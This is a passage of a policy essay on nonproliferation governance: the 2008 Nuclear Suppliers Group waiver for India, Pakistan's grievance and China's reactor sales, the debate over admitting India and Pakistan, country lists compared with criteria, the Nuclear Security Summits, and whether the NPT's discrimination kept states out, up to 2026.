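Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance to the exception, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. The association, a Washington organisation that favours strict controls, says they wanted to end trade if India conducted another nuclear test and to ban sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to India. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, had already ruled out what he called "prescriptive conditionalities".

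India helped write the text, although it was not a member of the group. Varadarajan (2008), a journalist at The Hindu, reported an Indian official's account of the drafting. Small committees proposed wording, the Americans passed it to the Indians, and the Indians accepted, changed or rejected it. Late on the second evening, India approved a final draft that several members of the group still opposed. No other country outside the supplier groups had had that much influence over their rules.

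Accounts differ on who held out last. The Arms Control Association names Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, while Pacific Forum (2019) names only the first two and reports that China was encouraging them. A news report from the time, *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*, lists China among the main holdouts and says that Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, made at least two dozen calls to win over governments. The American arms-control specialist Lewis (2008) wrote that it apparently took a direct appeal from Bush to China's president, Hu Jintao. All these accounts depend on diplomats describing closed meetings. If the accounts are right, China preferred to let smaller states object and did not want to be the only one blocking India once those states gave way.

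Two things made it easier for the objectors to agree to the exemption, which named India. On 5 September Mukherjee publicly repeated India's commitment to its halt on nuclear testing. The group was also negotiating a rule that would allow enrichment and reprocessing sales only to NPT members. It adopted that rule in 2011, excluding India from those sales without naming it.

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) contains the final waiver, which lets Nuclear Suppliers Group members sell India listed nuclear goods for use in inspected civilian plants. The waiver rests on India's commitments "as reiterated by India on September 5". New Zealand announced that an Indian nuclear test would make it "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements, but the text contains no such clause. If a member raises a concern, the group must meet. It can stop the trade only by consensus, the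 same rule that had made the waiver hard to obtain, so one friendly government could keep the trade going.

Individual suppliers can set stricter terms. American law ends nuclear trade with India if India conducts a nuclear test, unless the president intervenes, and a side note to Japan's 2016 agreement with India would suspend cooperation automatically in that case. Congress approved the American agreement within a month of the waiver, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

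### India's complaint eases and Pakistan's grows

On the day of the decision, Manmohan Singh said it marked the end of "the technology denial regime" (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2008). The decision largely removed the charge that India was being denied peaceful use of nuclear technology, since India could now import uranium and reactors. Under the waiver, the group's chair was also to consult India about changes to the guidelines, but India had no vote on them.

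The trade disappointed both countries. A 2010 Indian law made equipment suppliers liable for accidents on terms that kept most private foreign firms away, according to ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026). India has since eased that law. In June 2026 its nuclear capacity was 8.78 gigawatts, still below the ten its planners had hoped to reach by 2000. India remained short of that target eighteen years after most supplier controls were lifted, so those controls were evidently not the only obstacle.

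Pakistan wanted the same terms but did not get them. The United States had grounds for treating the two countries differently. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, confessed in 2004 to passing centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and there was no comparable case against India. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India by name instead of writing a rule based on proliferation records. Pakistan therefore had no published standard to meet and could plausibly say that friendship with Washington had decided the matter.

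The Arms Control Association also argues that imported fuel frees India's own uranium for bombs, and that Pakistan responded by speeding up its production of bomb material. The first claim is sound even if India keeps every promise, because buying fuel abroad for inspected reactors leaves more domestic uranium for uninspected ones. It is not known how much of that uranium India has used for bombs. The claim about Pakistan is harder to establish, since Pakistan was already building additional plutonium reactors before the waiver.

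China then made its own exception for Pakistan. When it joined the NSG in 2004, it had already agreed to supply two power reactors at Chashma. In October 2008, a month after the waiver, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that China would build two more there. China maintained that an earlier agreement covered them. They began operating in 2016 and 2017, and two larger Chinese reactors followed near Karachi. IAEA inspectors visit all of these reactors, but Pakistan keeps its military plants closed to them, so the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards should have barred the later sales. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* (2016) calls this trade non-compliant.

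The waiver probably did not cause these sales, because China had supplied Pakistan since the 1990s and had its own reasons to continue. But it weakened the objections to them. The United States had just argued that a trusted partner outside the NPT deserved an exemption, so it was in a weak position to complain when China helped a partner of its own. American officials could fairly answer that they had asked for the group's permission and China had not, though Pakistan and China could reply that Pakistan had no chance of getting permission.

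### The contest over membership

The United States endorsed Indian membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2010. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan followed within days. *NSG Membership for India and Pakistan* (Qutab 2019) notes that the group had never before had two nuclear-armed neighbours outside the NPT apply at once.

The group publishes "factors to be considered" when a government applies to join: whether it can supply listed goods, whether it follows the guidelines and enforces its own export law, whether it belongs to and complies with the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone or an equivalent agreement, and whether it supports non-proliferation more generally. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper The News, treats these as entry requirements, while India and its supporters read them as considerations to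 weigh, as their title suggests.

On that reading, India had a good case on merit. It could supply nuclear goods, had aligned its export lists with the group's, and met every factor except treaty membership. It could also point to France, which helped found the group and belonged to it for seventeen years before joining the NPT. Opponents answered that France was then an established exporter whose absence would have wrecked the controls, and that all the current members had joined the NPT. They argued that admitting India would reward it for staying out of the treaty.

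China wanted the members to agree on a formula for every state outside the treaty before considering individual applications. Pakistan supported this. If India entered first, it could use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out permanently. An article in the online magazine South Asian Voices (2017) argued that only a criteria-based approach could preserve the group's integrity. China's position was consistent with the treaty and also protected its ally. It would have been more persuasive if China had sought a common formula before selling Pakistan reactors.

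Other states besides China resisted India's bid at the June 2016 meeting in Seoul, including Switzerland and Austria, according to The News. The group ended that meeting by declaring "firm support" for the NPT and promising further talks about states outside the treaty, NDTV reported. Members discussed possible common criteria in Vienna that November, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016).

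On 6 December Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who later became head of the IAEA, circulated a draft of nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. He gave members six days to comment. None of the commitments required an applicant to join the NPT or sign the test ban treaty.

### Nine conditions and three countries

India, Pakistan and Israel are the only states that have never signed the NPT. Israel had not applied, but a uniform formula would have covered it too. The table compares the draft's conditions with what each country had done or could do.

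| Condition in the draft | India | Pakistan | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate civilian from other plants | Done, by its own definition | Largely so in practice, but no published plan | Would have to acknowledge a military side |
| Declare all civilian plants to the IAEA | Done | Not done | Not done |
| Safeguards agreement covering all declared civilian plants | In force | Separate agreements for particular plants | Agreement for particular items only |
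| Additional Protocol for civilian plants | In force, in a narrow version | None | None |
| Keep imports out of uninspected plants | Already a term of the waiver | Could promise | Could promise |
| Commit not to test | Voluntary halt only | Voluntary halt only | Has signed the test ban, not ratified it |
| Describe its policy on the test ban treaty | Could do so without signing | Could do so without signing | Could point to its signature |
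| Support disarmament and peaceful use | Long-standing declared policy | Could declare | Could declare in general terms |
| Join a consensus on other outsiders | Would give up a veto over Pakistan | Would give up a veto over India | Could promise |

India had already met the first five conditions, because the draft restated terms it had accepted in 2008. The draft also asked for some new commitments, so the Arms Control Association went slightly too far when it concluded that India could claim to satisfy the whole list without doing anything new. India had described its halt to testing as its own policy, which it could end, but the draft asked for a commitment to others. The Indian news site The Wire expected India to "recoil" at the testing clauses. The promise not to block Pakistan would also have been new.

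Pakistan would have had to file a declaration, negotiate a broader safeguards agreement and adopt an Additional Protocol. It could have done this in a few years, since its civilian power reactors were already open to inspectors. But even after joining, it could not have bought reactors from other members, because only India had the 2008 waiver. Pakistan's foreign ministry called the reported draft "clearly discriminatory", according to Arms Control Today's *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (2017).

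A drafter who wants to admit one country can turn what it has already done into conditions. Among India, Israel and Pakistan, requiring an Additional Protocol would admit only India. Requiring a signature on the test ban treaty would admit only Israel, as would excluding states that had conducted a nuclear test since 1970. Requiring a working nuclear power station would exclude only Israel. None of these rules names a country, and a diplomat could defend most of them on non-proliferation grounds.

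General wording is therefore weak evidence of fairness. A better test is whether an excluded state could qualify through its own efforts. The NPT's 1967 cut-off fails this test. Grossi's draft passes it for membership but fails it for trade, because Pakistan would still depend on being granted a separate exemption. Many governments trusted Pakistan less than India because Khan had exported centrifuge technology, but the draft did not mention this. A condition about past exports would have been more honest about that concern, and Pakistan could at least have argued about how far back the condition should reach.

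The group has not adopted a formula. It still had 48 member governments in May 2026, and neither India nor Pakistan was among them. In June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*, while The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* describes China as still opposed. India loses little trade by staying outside, which may explain why the stalemate has lasted, but it cannot block rules like the one on enrichment sales in 2011.

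### Country lists compared with criteria

A country list, unlike a criteria-based rule, names the states that are allowed or barred. During the Cold War, the Western allies ran a large country list through their Coordinating Committee (COCOM), which restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China from about 1950 until 1994. *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (Ford, 2022) describes how COCOM reclassified China. China faced tighter limits than the Soviet Union until 1972, when the members began treating the two alike. In 1980 they gave China a category of its own. By 1983 it was a "friendly, nonaligned country", and in 1985 they further simplified its purchases.

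China had not met any published condition; the list changed because the United States wanted China's help against Moscow. Ford takes this as evidence that controls should adapt to strategic circumstances. It also shows a list's weakness for buyers, since a Chinese factory planning a ten-year investment could not have known which category it would be in. Exporters find a list easier to use because they can look up the destination and know at once whether a sale is allowed. Criteria are more predictable for buyers if meeting them brings an automatic result, but the NSG's "factors" did not promise India one.

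Criteria are easier to game than country lists. A government can satisfy the wording of a criterion without reducing the danger, as India did when it counted a cancer hospital among its civilian nuclear facilities. A country barred by name cannot regain access this way, though it can still buy through an intermediary in an approved country or lobby to be reclassified.

Somebody also has to check whether a state meets the criteria, and keep checking. That can take years, as it did for the IAEA in Morocco. A list takes less work to run because officials make a judgment once and exporters follow it. But that judgment often rests on intelligence that the listed state cannot see or contest, so mistakes in it are harder to find.

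A country list is a more obvious insult than a criterion because it names the governments that others distrust. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, avoided naming major countries and referred to "countries of concern", which members understood to mean a few so-called rogue states. Russia, once COCOM's main target, became a member. Yet the rule that drew the charge of "apartheid" was a criterion, the NPT's cutoff date for nuclear tests. Governments resent a rule they cannot satisfy whether or not it names them, and they may resent it more if they think its general wording hides an intent to exclude them.

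One government can change its own list overnight, but groups that decide by consensus are slow whether they use criteria or country lists. The NSG argued for seventeen years before adopting full-scope safeguards, and India's waiver took three years even with the United States pushing hard. Enlarging a group slows it further. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann 2019) records complaints that new members make consensus harder to reach, and Goswami attributes some of Wassenaar's difficulty in adding new technologies to Russia's membership. A country list that treats outsiders well without admitting them avoids this added delay, as India's waiver did.

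The strongest argument for country lists is that they let officials consider things no criterion captures, such as a government's intentions or its ties to other states. But other governments can use the same discretion. Once the United States had used its own judgment about India, China could claim to be doing the same with Pakistan. Criteria also restrain the state that writes them, which is one reason powerful governments tend to prefer lists.

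### Lists with published conditions for moving up

Governments can combine criteria and country lists by publishing a list together with the conditions for moving to a better category. The 2008 waiver did this in part. It named only India but recorded the commitments that had earned the exception, so Pakistan could read what India had promised. However, it had no provision allowing other states that made and kept the same commitments to apply for the same treatment.

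If the group had added one, Pakistan would have started in the lowest category, where members may not sell it reactors. To move up, it would have had to complete the declaration, safeguards agreement and Protocol in the table, and then go ten years without an illicit export of enrichment technology. Members would have had to decide within a year of its application, and any objecting government would have had to name the condition Pakistan had failed. A later breach would have moved it down again. The United States could have kept Pakistan out in 2008 because of Khan's record, while giving it a reason to improve its controls and making China's claim to a special exception harder to defend.

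The hybrid would have been difficult to negotiate, because India wanted an exemption without conditions and would have opposed a route for Pakistan. It also creates a new risk for the states that run it, because a country that meets every condition and is still refused has a stronger grievance than one that was promised nothing. Governments that want to keep the final decision are therefore tempted to call their conditions "factors", which removes most of the benefit.

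Each step up must also benefit the state that takes it. Only three states have used the missile regime's procedure for outsiders, which gives them no vote. India accepted inspections because it got fuel and reactors in return. In January 2025 the United States tried country tiers for AI chips, with conditions for better treatment, and the benefit of moving up also depended on what the upper tier could buy.

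## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016, and non-aligned suspicion

In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama said he wanted to secure all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The NPT and the supplier groups govern which states may have nuclear technology, whereas Obama was asking whoever already held bomb-usable material to guard it properly or get rid of it. The four Nuclear Security Summits that followed are therefore the closest nuclear precedent for rules on protecting AI model weights from theft. Many non-aligned governments distrusted the summits, even though the summits did not reserve the material for a privileged class.

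### How the summits worked

Obama feared that terrorists would steal or buy material for a nuclear bomb. Producing highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains at least 20% uranium-235, is the hardest part of making a simple bomb, and a group that obtained enough of it could skip that step. Research reactors in many countries ran on HEU, including one at Kyoto University and another at the University of Alberta.

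Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The host governments decided whom to invite, and they never invited Iran or North Korea. According to SIPRI, the same states took part in 2012 and 2014. The 53 countries at The Hague included many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, as well as India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the NPT.

Each summit ended with a communiqué that every participant had to accept, which kept it general. Governments also made their own promises and reported on them at the next summit. From 2012, groups of willing countries could go further in joint statements, which diplomats called "gift baskets". Jordan led 20 countries in a statement on nuclear smuggling. Indonesia worked with VERTIC, a London research organisation, on a model security law that any country could adapt, and 29 countries backed it.

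None of these promises was legally binding. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2015), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, found that gift baskets did best when they named a specific result and a date. The next summit then served as a deadline. European producers of medical isotopes still missed a 2015 target for giving up HEU. In Seoul, the leaders set a deadline of the end of 2014 for bringing into force a 2005 amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material, but it took effect in May 2016. The amendment extended the treaty, which had covered material in international transit, to domestic storage, use and transport. The United States promised in 2010 to ratify the amendment and did so in 2015.

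### How much material the summits removed

When the first summit opened, 32 countries had weapons-usable material. *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone* (Davenport, 2016) puts the number at 22 by April 2016. Obama said that governments had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, enough for 150 weapons. Argentina diluted its last four kilograms of HEU, which left South America with no weapons-usable material.

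The summits were not responsible for all of these removals. Cann and her colleagues list twelve places that gave up their HEU "since the summit process began", but by their own dates Romania, Taiwan, Libya, Turkey and Chile finished before the first summit. Serbia and Austria finished later but did not take part in the summits. That leaves Mexico, Ukraine, the Czech Republic, Vietnam and Hungary. Mexico and Ukraine announced their removals in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. But the United States was already helping countries return HEU before Obama took office, and Poland had been shipping it back to Russia since 2006.

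### The non-aligned objections

The complaint about exclusion from rule-making concerned who was invited to the summits. In a 2026 statement, the Non-Aligned Movement held that any multilateral rules on nuclear security should come from within the IAEA, to which almost every state belongs. The gift baskets did not bind states that had not signed them, so this complaint was weaker than the one against the supplier groups. It was stronger for the last summit, where participants adopted action plans for the United Nations, the IAEA and INTERPOL. The final communiqué, in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2016), called the plans voluntary, but about fifty governments could still arrive at the IAEA with a position they had agreed without the uninvited states.

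Many developing countries also feared that security would become another ground for denying peaceful use. The movement's 2026 statement insists that security measures "must not be used as a pretext or leverage" for restricting peaceful use. The G77 (2026), a larger bloc of developing countries, similarly told the IAEA's board that safety and security considerations could not become preconditions for states' right to use small reactors. There is no clear case of a summit pledge stopping a sale, but the fear had some basis. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, describes efforts in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to give exporters a larger role in getting their customers to follow good security practices. Disagreement between the United States and Russia stalled these efforts.

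The third objection was cost. A country whose only radioactive material is in hospitals still has to write laws, train staff and file reports. The organisers partly accepted this. In 2016 the Netherlands led 17 countries in proposing a single reporting form, and their *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting* conceded that reporting could be "burdensome for States". Giving up HEU also saved countries the expense of guarding it, and richer governments paid for many of the improvements. Holgate reports that this help is now declining, with less money going into the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund from fewer donors.

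The strongest objection was that the summits left out military stocks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimated in January 2016 that 83 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material was in military hands. The United States had 586 tonnes of HEU in 2013, and the 3.8 tons removed or secured in six years of summits equalled less than one per cent of that stock.

At The Hague, Brazil and 14 other countries issued a joint statement, *In Larger Security*. It asked the nuclear powers to protect their military material as well, report regularly on how they did so, and set up a way to share that information. The Netherlands, the host, had also wanted more attention to military stocks, but the communiqué contained no specific language on them. Brazil organised a second version with 16 signatories, *Joint Statement on In Larger Security* (2016), which declared that security could not improve if governments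 worked only on "the relatively small quantity of nuclear materials in peaceful use".

A defender of the summits can answer that military sites' share of the material overstates their share of the risk, because soldiers usually guard a weapons depot better than a university guards its reactor. That justifies starting with civilian sites, but not exempting military ones from reporting, because other governments cannot check how well the soldiers do their job. In its *National Statement* to the 2016 summit, Brazil complained that military facilities were subject to no international oversight. Brazil's group weakened its case by also demanding disarmament, which the nuclear powers were never going to negotiate at these meetings. Its narrower demand for oversight of military sites got a small response in 2016, when the United States published the size of its HEU stock for the first time in 15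 years and outlined how it protects its military material.

### Who declined the 2014 initiative

The most ambitious gift basket came from the three host governments, the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands. The IAEA circulated it to all members in October 2014 as INFCIRC/869. Subscribers promise to:

1. accept the IAEA's basic principles of nuclear security;
2. meet the intent of its more detailed recommendations in their national rules;
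3. assess themselves, invite outside reviewers from time to time and act on the advice;
4. make sure that the people responsible for security are competent.

The recommendations themselves are voluntary, but a government that writes them into its own law makes them binding at home.

Of the 53 countries at The Hague, 35 signed the implementation pledge. Security Magazine's *35 Countries Pledge to Boost Nuclear Material Security* (2014) reported that Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. Neither did Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia or South Africa, all of which had backed the statement on military material. These five cases suggest that the grievance was the cause, but the full lists support that only weakly. Eight of the statement's 15 backers (53 per cent) signed the pledge, including Mexico, Algeria and Vietnam, compared with 27 of the other 38 participants (71 per cent). With so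 few countries, the gap could be chance.

Some countries that refused the pledge still worked to improve their nuclear security. According to the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016* (2016), Brazil was rewriting its security regulations in line with IAEA recommendations, and Egypt was improving protection at its two research reactors with the agency's help. Both countries also refuse the IAEA's wider inspections, and they seem to have objected more to making a new promise on the organisers' terms than to improving physical security.

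China and India joined INFCIRC/869 in 2016. India's formal letter to the IAEA is dated 20 June, four days before its bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group stalled in Seoul, so it had reason to advertise its good conduct at the time. Pakistan stayed out of INFCIRC/869 but ratified the amended treaty shortly before the 2016 summit. South Africa, which Holgate calls a frequent sceptic of stronger nuclear security, ratified the treaty in 2024. Pakistan's and South Africa's choices fit the non-aligned preference for rules that all states can help to write, but they don't prove that this was the motive.

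### Russia stays away

Russia attended the first three summits, but in October 2014 it skipped a planning meeting for the fourth. It complained that the three previous hosts dominated the preparations and that the summit would give instructions to the IAEA. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the format showed "the countries' inequality in preparing final documents". India and Brazil had made the same charge of exclusion from rule-making against the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

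The timing of Russia's boycott suggests another motive. Russia had seized Crimea in early 2014, and the other Group of Eight powers had expelled it. A diplomat quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Plans Nuclear Summit Boycott* said the changed political atmosphere had contributed to the decision, but that Moscow already had reservations. At the 2012 Seoul summit, Russia had signed only the joint statements of two groups in which it held a leading position, which supports the diplomat's second point. But Russia's complaint about the hosts' privileges is hard to take at face value, because it could have hosted the 2012 summit and shaped the agenda itself. Hudson Institute's *Russia US Nuclear Cooperation Implodes* notes that it declined in favour of South Korea.

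Practical cooperation continued for a while despite the boycott. In January 2015, two months after Russia announced that it would not help prepare the summit, it took back 36 kg of spent HEU fuel from Kazakhstan with American and IAEA assistance.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council had already tried a more forceful method in April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution obliges every state to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups, and to control and protect the materials used to make them. This permanent obligation was set by the Council's fifteen members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, each of which had a veto.

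The charge of exclusion is stronger against Security Council Resolution 1540 than against the summits, because no country could decline to be bound by it. Defenders answer that every UN member accepted the Council's authority when it joined. Critics reply that members agreed to let the Council deal with particular threats, not to let it legislate in general. The Council was at least more varied than a supplier group, since Brazil, Algeria and Pakistan held temporary seats and voted for the resolution.

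Although the duty was binding, Holgate describes progress as slow and adds that disputes among the Council's permanent members have hampered the experts who monitor it. In 2022 the Council extended the experts' work to 2032. Supporters at the 2016 summit called full implementation "a long-term endeavour". The resolution applied to countries that no summit host had invited, but it could not supply the border guards and trained officials that poor governments needed. Countries outside the summits could still use it. In 2014, for example, Croatia, which was not at the summits, and Poland, which was, checked each other's compliance.

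### Did a small group move faster?

The organisers invited about fifty countries, arguing that a small group of willing states could do more, sooner, than a universal body in which any state can object. Events after 2016 partly support this argument. The leaders left their agenda to the IAEA and other existing bodies. The IAEA's nuclear security conference in May 2024 drew people from 142 countries, but it could not agree on a ministerial declaration because Iran objected (Davenport, 2024, *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA*). The co-presidents, from Australia and Kazakhstan, issued their own statement instead.

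The IAEA's first universal conference on nuclear security, in 2013, brought together 125 countries and did produce a declaration by consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*. The summits were then at their height, and relations between Washington and Moscow had not yet collapsed. These political conditions probably explain more of the difference between 2013 and 2024 than the number of countries attending.

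The summits' pledges have not lasted well. Holgate, who helped run the process from the Obama White House, says that most of those circulated through the IAEA are dormant. Only the pledge on insider threats gained a new country in the five years to June 2025. The contact group that was supposed to continue the work is "moribund". The decline is partly due to presidents no longer attending and partly to Russia's war on Ukraine, but the joint statements also had few supporters among governments that had not written them.

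| Measure | Who wrote it | Whom it binds | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/869 | Three summit hosts, 2014 | Nobody legally | 35 subscribers in 2014, 38 at the 2016 summit, almost none since |
| Resolution 1540 | Fifteen Security Council members, 2004 | Every state | Slow progress; monitoring extended to 2032 |
| Amended treaty on protecting nuclear material | Members of the original treaty, 2005 | States that ratify it | 102 ratifications in April 2016, 138 members by October 2025 |

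The amended treaty took almost eleven years to gather enough ratifications to take effect. The summits evidently sped this up, since several governments completed their ratifications just before the 2016 summit. The treaty gained 36 more members after the summits ended, according to figures in Energy Jobline (2025). The small group got governments to act faster, but it was the treaty, negotiated by a much wider membership, that kept attracting countries.

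## Whether the grievance kept states out, to 2026

Most of the governments that called the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) discriminatory are now members. Many early critics denounced it as unfair, according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, and Argentine officials called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". Argentina joined in 1995, when the treaty still divided states into two classes using the 1967 cut-off date set in 1968.

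| State | Main charge | What it refused | What changed | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Unequal status, denial of peaceful use | NPT, test ban | Tested in 1998; suppliers exempted it in 2008 | No |
| Pakistan | Selective exception in India's favour | NPT, while India stayed out | Tested in 1998; no exemption from suppliers | No |
| Brazil | Unequal status, denial of peaceful use, later unequal burden | NPT until 1998; still refuses the Additional Protocol | Civilian rule, mutual inspections, better relations with Washington | 1998 |
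| Argentina | Unequal status, denial of peaceful use | NPT until 1995; still refuses the Additional Protocol | As for Brazil | 1995 |
| Egypt | Selective exception for Israel | Ratification until 1981; still refuses the Additional Protocol | Peace with Israel in 1979, plans to buy reactors | 1981 |
| South Africa | Unequal burden, since inspections might expose its uranium industry | NPT until 1991 | Threats on its borders receded; it dismantled its bombs | 1991 |

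In the four states that joined, the government's situation changed. India and Pakistan, which stayed out, each had nuclear weapons and a hostile neighbour that had them too. South Africa also had nuclear weapons, but by 1990 it no longer had an enemy it thought they would deter.

These six states all complained of discrimination, so they are a biased sample. Israel has never joined the treaty, though it rarely calls it discriminatory. France and China stayed out until 1992 even though they could have joined as nuclear-weapon states, and China denounced the treaty for years as a superpower monopoly. Mexico has criticised the nuclear powers for decades but was among the first to ratify. The grievance was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a state out.

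### What the statistics can show

In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies of the NPT's effect on proliferation. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that such results are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to join. Some never wanted the bomb and lose nothing by signing. Others want it but sign because their allies press them or because they need nuclear technology, and are then hindered by inspections. A government can also inherit the treaty from its predecessors, as Iran's revolutionary leaders did in 1979. All of these governments count as members in the data, and those that want a bomb have good reason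 to hide it.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then comparing similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. They estimated the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

Such matching cannot account for factors that researchers can't observe, such as a secret wish for the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers it the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any data can settle the question, since nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random. Very few states have built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began, so reclassifying a few events can change a result.

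The study measures how membership affects the pursuit of weapons, but it does not measure grievance. Its findings suggest that losing a member would be a real loss, which gives the nuclear powers a reason to care whether other states think the treaty is fair. The findings do not show whether fairer terms would win more cooperation, because the treaty has had the same two classes of member since 1968 and there is no fairer version to compare it with.

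### Telling a grievance from an interest

In her work on fairness, Tannenwald instead compares the treaty with principles of justice and examines what governments say about it. This approach can show that a complaint is coherent, widely held and made by states with no interest in a bomb. It is less good at showing how much the complaint influences a decision, because a government risks almost nothing by making a speech at a review conference.

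Private papers help distinguish sincere objections from tactics, and India's from 1968 show both. But archives open decades late, and few of the governments concerned have opened theirs.

Researchers can also look at what a government does after its complaint has been met. India was still campaigning against the supplier groups in 1998, but it has since obtained its nuclear waiver and joined three of the four groups. According to SIPRI, it abstained on China's "peaceful uses" resolutions, which criticise export controls. India's tone softened even though the NPT's cut-off date still excludes it from the upper tier. This suggests that India objected to the supplier groups largely because it was outside them.

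The most useful comparison is between states that share the grievance but have different interests, such as Brazil, which has not accepted the Additional Protocol, and Mexico and South Africa, two other critics that have. More than a hundred governments share the grievance, so it cannot explain why a few of them behave differently. It can still matter in those few, by making a refusal look respectable when it would otherwise look like concealment.

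However, interest and grievance are sometimes the same motive, so no method can measure how much each contributed. India, for example, resented the status that the treaty's cut-off date gave China.

### Leaving the treaty

Only North Korea has left the NPT, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* noted fifty years into the treaty. It first announced its withdrawal in 1993 and left in 2003. It accused the inspectors of bias, but it tested a bomb three years after leaving, and a government seeking a bomb would have wanted the inspectors gone however fair they were.

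The low number of departures makes members look more content than they are. A state that expels inspectors alerts its rivals to what it may be planning and risks sanctions or attack. It can make the same complaints from inside the treaty without those risks. Not every member joined freely, either. After India's 1974 test, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and material from states that had not ratified the treaty.

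Iran is the hardest recent case. The United States and Israel have attacked its inspected nuclear facilities, and Iran dates the start of a second war to 28 February 2026. Its grievance is serious, although it also has a long record of breaching its safeguards agreement. In May 2026 Iran was still attending the treaty's review conference as a member.

There is therefore strong evidence, from both the arms race of the 1970s and early 1980s and the decades of shrinking arsenals that followed, that the charge of discrimination does not by itself drive members out. It is less certain that this will remain true indefinitely. In May 2026 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their obligations if the nuclear powers neglected theirs. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired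 that February.

### Refusing new duties

In a 2010 law-journal article, Andrew Grotto asked why states that oppose nuclear proliferation resist new obligations to prevent it. Part of the answer is self-interest. A government that has no plans for a bomb gains little from letting inspectors see more of its territory. The benefit goes mostly to other countries, while its own officials and factories bear the burden. It would prefer that its neighbours accept the Additional Protocol while it remained exempt.

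The grievance adds to this by giving the government a public reason to refuse. Brazil, for example, cites the nuclear powers' record on disarmament.

Supporters of arms control believe that progress on disarmament would make other states more willing to accept new duties, a claim diplomats call "linkage". Scheinman (2021) describes NPT members as divided into rigid camps over it. Some treat slow disarmament as bad faith, while others attribute it to relations between the major powers. They also disagree about whether a new arms treaty, or the test ban's entry into force, would affect other states' decisions.

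The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined linkage in International Security in 2012. He distinguished the ways disarmament might influence other governments and found reasons to expect a modest effect. This kind of reasoning can identify plausible influences but cannot measure them.

The historical evidence for a link between disarmament and non-proliferation is rough and ambiguous. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all joined the treaty in the 1990s, while the superpowers were cutting their arsenals, which fits such a link. But the end of the Cold War also removed threats, weakened military governments and made the United States the most sought-after partner, and any of these could explain the timing. The cuts also did not persuade Brazil to accept the Additional Protocol.

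The grievance has made states less willing to accept new duties, though usually alongside other reasons. At one review conference, the non-aligned states declined as a group to endorse stronger inspections, which is hard to explain by their individual interests. When governments decided separately, most accepted the Protocol. Those that still refuse generally have a further reason, such as Brazil's submarine or Egypt's wish to pressure Israel. The comparison with Mexico and South Africa supports this finding, but it covers only a few countries, so confidence in the finding should be moderate.

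### The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

The treaty's members review it about every five years and by custom adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They last adopted one in 2010. Of the three failures since then, only the first had much to do with the grievance.

In 2015 Egypt and other Arab states insisted that a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction begin by March 2016, as the next step on the promise they had received in 1995. The United States, Britain and Canada refused, and the United States finally blocked consensus. Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015) reports that an American official called the timetable unrealistic. The underlying charge was that exceptions were made selectively, since the proposal would have put pressure on Israel.

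In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station. The objection was unrelated to unequal treatment of non-nuclear states.

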